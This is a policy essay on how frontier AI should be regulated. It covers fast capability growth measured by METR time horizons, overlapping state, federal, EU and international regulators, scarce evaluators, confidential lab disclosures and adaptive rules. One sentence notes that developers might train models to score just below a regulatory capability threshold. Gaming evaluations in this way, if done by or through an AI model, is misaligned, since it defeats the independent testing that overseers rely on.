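The FAA took four and a half years to write its first general drone rule, but the drones Americans flew by then were recognisably better versions of the earlier ones. Frontier AI models change far more in a few years. METR, an independent organisation that tests them, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated in November that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, double about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours.

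That rate means a tenfold increase in a year. The table shows how much time horizons would grow in the time that some of the quickest legal changes in the earlier cases took. The last column uses the slower rate that METR (2026) gave for 2019 to 2025, a doubling every seven months.

| Legal change | Time taken | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
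| Georgia softens its mortgage law | 2 months | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| Experts draft the EU's code of practice | 9 months | 6 times | 2.4 times |
| The EU bans "nudifier" services | 11 months | 8 times | 3 times |
| The FDA simplifies its rules on genetic risk reports | 14 months | 15 times | 4 times |

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. It changed by less than 10 percent when ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The horizons are less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected tasks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models completed and 41 times as long as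 those Google's models completed. The table therefore probably overstates progress on messy real work, and it provides little direct evidence about danger.

Fast growth does make uneven protection worse, though. Suppose one regulator covers everybody after 12 months, while two states of equal size act after 6 and 18 months. The average wait is the same. But at METR's rate, time horizons have grown 10-fold when the single regulator acts, 3-fold when the early state acts and 32-fold when the late state acts. The average for the two states is nearly 18-fold. If danger grows with capability, people in the late state lose more than people in the early state gain.

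### A handful of developers

That example assumes that each state protects only its own residents, as with data breaches and mortgages. Frontier AI comes from so few companies that one strong jurisdiction can affect almost all of it. The closest earlier case is the FDA's letter to 23andMe, which affected nearly the whole market for genetic health reports. Some of the changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT in response to Italy's order applied to users across Europe, and anyone can read the safety frameworks that California requires.

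Because the industry is so concentrated, having many regulators also teaches much less than advocates hope. Economists could estimate the effect of breach laws because some states had one and others did not. But the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to the same few developers. If those developers become more careful in 2027, researchers will have no unregulated group to compare them with and no good way to tell which state's law helped, or whether the EU's did.

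### Where a developer could go

American lenders escaped state interest limits by basing themselves in a permissive state. AI developers would gain less by moving the computers that train their models, because the EU's AI Act applies to any company that sells a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. A developer that wants to avoid the rules has to give up European customers.

Meta has come closest to withdrawing from the EU over regulation. In July 2024 it said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Its main dispute was over data protection law, not AI safety. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, then excluded companies based in the EU and people living there, although Europeans could still use products that others built with the models. OpenAI's chief executive,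 Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but took the remark back within days.

There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving its headquarters or its training to escape a safety rule. This is weak evidence that developers can't move, since the rules so far mostly require disclosure. A rule that delayed a profitable model by six months would be a better test.

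A developer can more easily avoid rules on releasing a model by keeping it for its own use. Neither the AI Act's rules for models on the market nor California's reporting duty would prevent this.

Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, for anyone to download. No regulator can recall those copies. If such a model is dangerous, strict rules in one country give little protection when another country's rules allow its release.

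### Who understands the models

Every new regulator needs experts, and few are available in frontier AI. If the EU's 36 evaluators were split among its 27 member states, each country would have one or two. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item, reported that eight think tanks had asked the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030.

| Body | Expertise | Access to models | Power over a release |
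|---|---|---|---|
| American centre (CAISSI) | A "tiny" division, according to ABC News | Voluntary | None |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Voluntary | None |
| EU AI Office | 36 people in its evaluation unit | Can demand it | Can restrict or recall a model |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Mainly handles natural disasters | Receives written reports | None |

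The American centre began as the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. PBS News gives its present name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It relies partly on private help. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, in October. Meta, which develops models itself, bought nearly half of Scale in 2025. A small regulator may have no better choice than such a partnership, but it makes it harder to be sure that the tests are independent.

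State insurance and banking departments usually had some staff who understood older products when they began regulating new ones. State offices that receive frontier AI reports have no comparable background, so the earlier cases probably make states look more capable than they will be with frontier AI.

### What the labs keep secret

States copied California's breach law because ChoicePoint's letters became public, but frontier developers may find things they should not publish. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the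 weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

Telling fifty state regulators would have been reckless, because a leak could have helped attackers before anyone had replaced the weak cryptography. The case is a good argument for one central body that can receive secrets. It's also an argument for somebody to check that body, because two companies and one government chose when the public would find out, and outsiders can't judge whether they chose well. The state incident laws would probably not have required a report, since nobody had yet suffered harm.

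Agencies within the same government gave conflicting accounts. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the AI models' discoveries of encryption flaws "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (The Rupture Brief, 2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the conflicting warnings rattled markets before the labs and the administration coordinated their response.

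### Harm that nobody can undo

In most of the earlier cases, regulators acted after customers had lost money, data or homes. A later rule could still protect the next customers, and some victims got their money back. If a model helped somebody release an engineered virus, even a fast response could come too late. Time to first action, which can be counted from the first documented harm, would then be a poor measure of success.

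Waiting for evidence is also riskier when developers don't know what their own models can do. According to *Radical Optionality*, a work on governing AI under extreme uncertainty, AI systems may have capabilities that their creators are initially unaware of.

Overlapping regulators can help if any one of them can block a dangerous release. Suppose three regulators test each model, their mistakes are independent, and each spots a serious danger 70 percent of the time. All three would miss it only 2.7 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for one regulator. But more regulators also means more false alarms. If each wrongly blocks a safe model 5 percent of the time, three together would block 14 percent of safe models, and fifty would block 92 percent. A few regulators that can each block a release may therefore be much better than one, but fifty would be worse than three.

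The arithmetic overstates the advantage of having three regulators, because in practice they would often make the same mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from evaluators they choose. "Entirely" is too strong, since government institutes also run their own tests, but three regulators reading the same company report are not much better than one.

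### Dividing the work job by job

Some tasks suit many regulators because they need speed or local knowledge, while others suit only a few because they need secrecy or scarce expertise. *Designing Regulation Across Organizations* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2021) offers a method for telling them apart. The method is to decide, for each government function, where authority should sit on three scales: centralised to decentralised, overlapping to distinct, and coordinated to independent. The nine functions are funding, research and monitoring, sharing information, analysing information, planning, setting standards, issuing permits, inspecting and enforcing.

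Under one definition, two regulators overlap only if they do the same job on the same subject. By that definition, the fifty data breach laws barely overlap, but the three state frontier AI laws do, because they require much the same disclosures from the same companies. If New York stopped enforcing its law, New Yorkers could still read the disclosures California requires. Landau's argument for redundancy therefore applies better to frontier AI than to data breaches.

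Camacho and Glicksman's main criticism is that legislators often change the wrong feature of how authority is arranged. After the September 11 attacks, investigators blamed poor communication between intelligence agencies, which was a coordination problem, but Congress mostly centralised the agencies' work under a new director. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose lenient supervisors. Camacho and Glicksman think the direct remedy was more overlap, so that a strict regulator could still act when a lenient one did not. At Washington Mutual, for example, the FDIC saw the danger but could only advise the lead supervisor.

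For frontier AI, the method suggests roughly this division:

| Job | Who should do it | How much overlap | What to coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding problems | Developers, victims, researchers and officials at every level | A lot | One shared store of incident reports |
| Testing models | Two or three expert national bodies | Some | Methods and security, but not conclusions |
| Setting standards | One national regulator, with room for a few stricter rules | Limited | Definitions and reporting forms |
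| Enforcing | The national regulator and state attorneys general | A lot | Notice of each other's cases, without a veto |

In food safety, Camacho and Glicksman would centralise data collection, because scattered records make outbreaks hard to trace, but let several agencies analyse the data, since each may notice something different. AI incidents can also be hard to trace, since a victim such as Hugging Face may not know whose agents are responsible. But the three states with frontier laws each collect reports separately. A shared database of reports would fix this without taking power from any regulator, although fewer people should have access to the most dangerous findings.

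Testing frontier AI requires scarcer experts and more confidential information than other regulatory work, so having fifty testing bodies would make no sense. Having two is still safer than having one, because political trouble at a sole tester would affect the testing of every model. The American and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024. Since then, the White House has put pressure on the American institute, while the British one has kept working.

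Camacho and Glicksman's *A Better Approach to Factoring Federalism Considerations into Regulatory Strategies* uses the Clean Air Act as its example for standards. Only the federal Environmental Protection Agency sets national limits on pollution in the air, but states can adopt stricter standards for new factories. California can also seek the agency's approval for stricter car standards, which other states may then copy, so carmakers face two sets of standards instead of fifty. The weakness is that California's car standards depend on federal approval, which the Trump administration revoked in 2019. Floor preemption with no approval requirement would avoid that problem.

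Overlapping authority is most workable in enforcement. Bonta could sue OpenAI under ordinary consumer law without first agreeing on a technical standard with anyone, and the EU's AI Office could question the company separately. The drawback is duplicate requests for documents, which regulators could reduce by sharing what they collect.

None of this settles how much overlap is enough. Camacho and Glicksman admit that the answer depends on which values policymakers put first, and that there is little evidence comparing the alternatives. Their closest parallel to frontier AI is geoengineering, large-scale intervention in the climate that one person could start and that might be irreversible. They suggest central control of geoengineering research and use, overlapping authority as a safety net, and international coordination. Someone more worried about losing useful models than about catastrophe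 could reasonably prefer less overlap.

### Would a global body be slow and brittle?

Geoengineering and dangerous AI models can both cause harm across borders, so some writers want one international regulator. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew on the history of treaties and expected such a body to be slow to create. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on a 26 percent tariff cut in eight months, but in the round that began in 1986, 125 countries needed 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. Negotiations over new technology are especially hard when a few countries have far more at stake or when companies know more than governments, and both are true of AI.

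They also thought a global body might be too brittle to adapt when the problem changed. Companies could concentrate their lobbying on it. If it failed publicly, governments might lose confidence in better proposals, and if it survived but did little, it could block them. Many separate bodies would all have to fail at once to do the same damage. A powerful body would also have to choose between strict rules that few countries accept and weak ones that most accept.

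Cihon and colleagues also took the case for a central body seriously. Such a body can make countries follow common rules, as the World Trade Organization has done. Separate treaties can also work against each other. For example, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, led companies to adopt replacement chemicals that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took almost thirty years to agree to phase them down. Poor countries and campaign groups struggle to attend dozens of meetings, while powerful companies can send people to all of them. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a central body's brittleness depends mostly on its design. They recommended waiting and watching whether the separate bodies contradicted each other, cooperated and filled gaps.

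International steps since then support their prediction of slowness. Canada and France proposed an international AI panel in 2018, and the United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019. A looser partnership began in 2020 and merged into the work of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2024. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI, which only writes reports, in August 2025, seven years after the 2018 proposal.

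Smaller or less formal efforts moved faster. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on frontier AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain within a year of ChatGPT's release. Ten countries and the EU agreed to link their AI safety institutes in May 2024. But neither agreement was binding, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the 2025 summit in Paris.

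The Council of Europe's AI convention, the main treaty on AI, illustrates the choice between strict rules and wide membership. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. The convention lets governments decide how far to apply its duties directly to private companies, and it leaves out national security. By the end of 2025 it had not entered into force.

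The separate bodies have seldom contradicted each other and have cooperated somewhat. They have left the largest gap open because none of them can inspect a developer or stop a model worldwide. Nobody has built a global regulator, so it is unknown whether one would be brittle. The nearest example is the EU's AI Office, which took years to create but sent its first formal requests three weeks after gaining its powers.

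A compromise is to internationalise only some of the work. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a joint report by the Centre for Future Generations and several research institutes, recommends stronger international coordination on testing models, monitoring incidents, overseeing companies that supply computing power, managing risk and tracing the origin of AI-made content. It finds less benefit in coordinating on data privacy, bias and the distribution of chips. Its list agrees fairly well with what the job-by-job method suggests within one country.

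### Rules that can change

Whoever writes the rules will probably get some of them wrong. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends that regulators of new technologies plan to revise their rules by default. For rare but extreme risks, it advises them to describe the possible disaster and work through scenarios instead of waiting to learn from one.

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law, but it can also remove protection by accident. An American law that shielded companies from lawsuits for sharing information about cyberattacks lapsed at the end of September 2025 because Congress had not renewed it. Congress revived it six weeks later in the bill that ended a government shutdown. So it matters which part of a law expires. If a federal AI law's safety duties were permanent but its ban on state rules ended after three years, inaction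 in Congress would return power to the states while the safety duties continued to protect the public.

Scheduled reviews are safer but easy to ignore. The Clean Air Act requires a review of national air limits every five years, yet the EPA set its limit for lead in 1978 and did not revise it until 2008, after campaigners had gone to court. The EU's AI Act provides for yearly reviews of its lists of banned and high-risk uses and four-yearly reviews of much of the rest. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* criticises both intervals as too long and notes that a technical breakthrough would not automatically change the rules, because the Commission decides whether to propose a change. At METR's rate, time horizons would grow tenfold between yearly reviews.

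Legislators could avoid some of the delay by writing stricter duties now and having them take effect when models reach a measured level of ability. The computing thresholds in California's law and the EU's act work in a similar way. If time horizons were the measure, a 2.3-fold error would shift the start date by only about four months at METR's rate, much less than the time it takes to pass a law. A 33-fold error, the gap Naam found between projections and OpenAI's real work, would shift it by about a year and a half. Developers might also train models to score just below the threshold, so an independent party would have to run the tests.

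The other option is to put broad duties in the law and let a regulator write the details, as the EU does with its code of practice. American legislators would have to grant that power explicitly, or the regulator's rules could fail in court as the FDA's laboratory rule did.

A regulator that can tighten a rule quickly can usually weaken it just as quickly, as the FCC did with net neutrality after a change of president. The EU's AI Act partly guards against this. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list, but it can remove one only if the use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.
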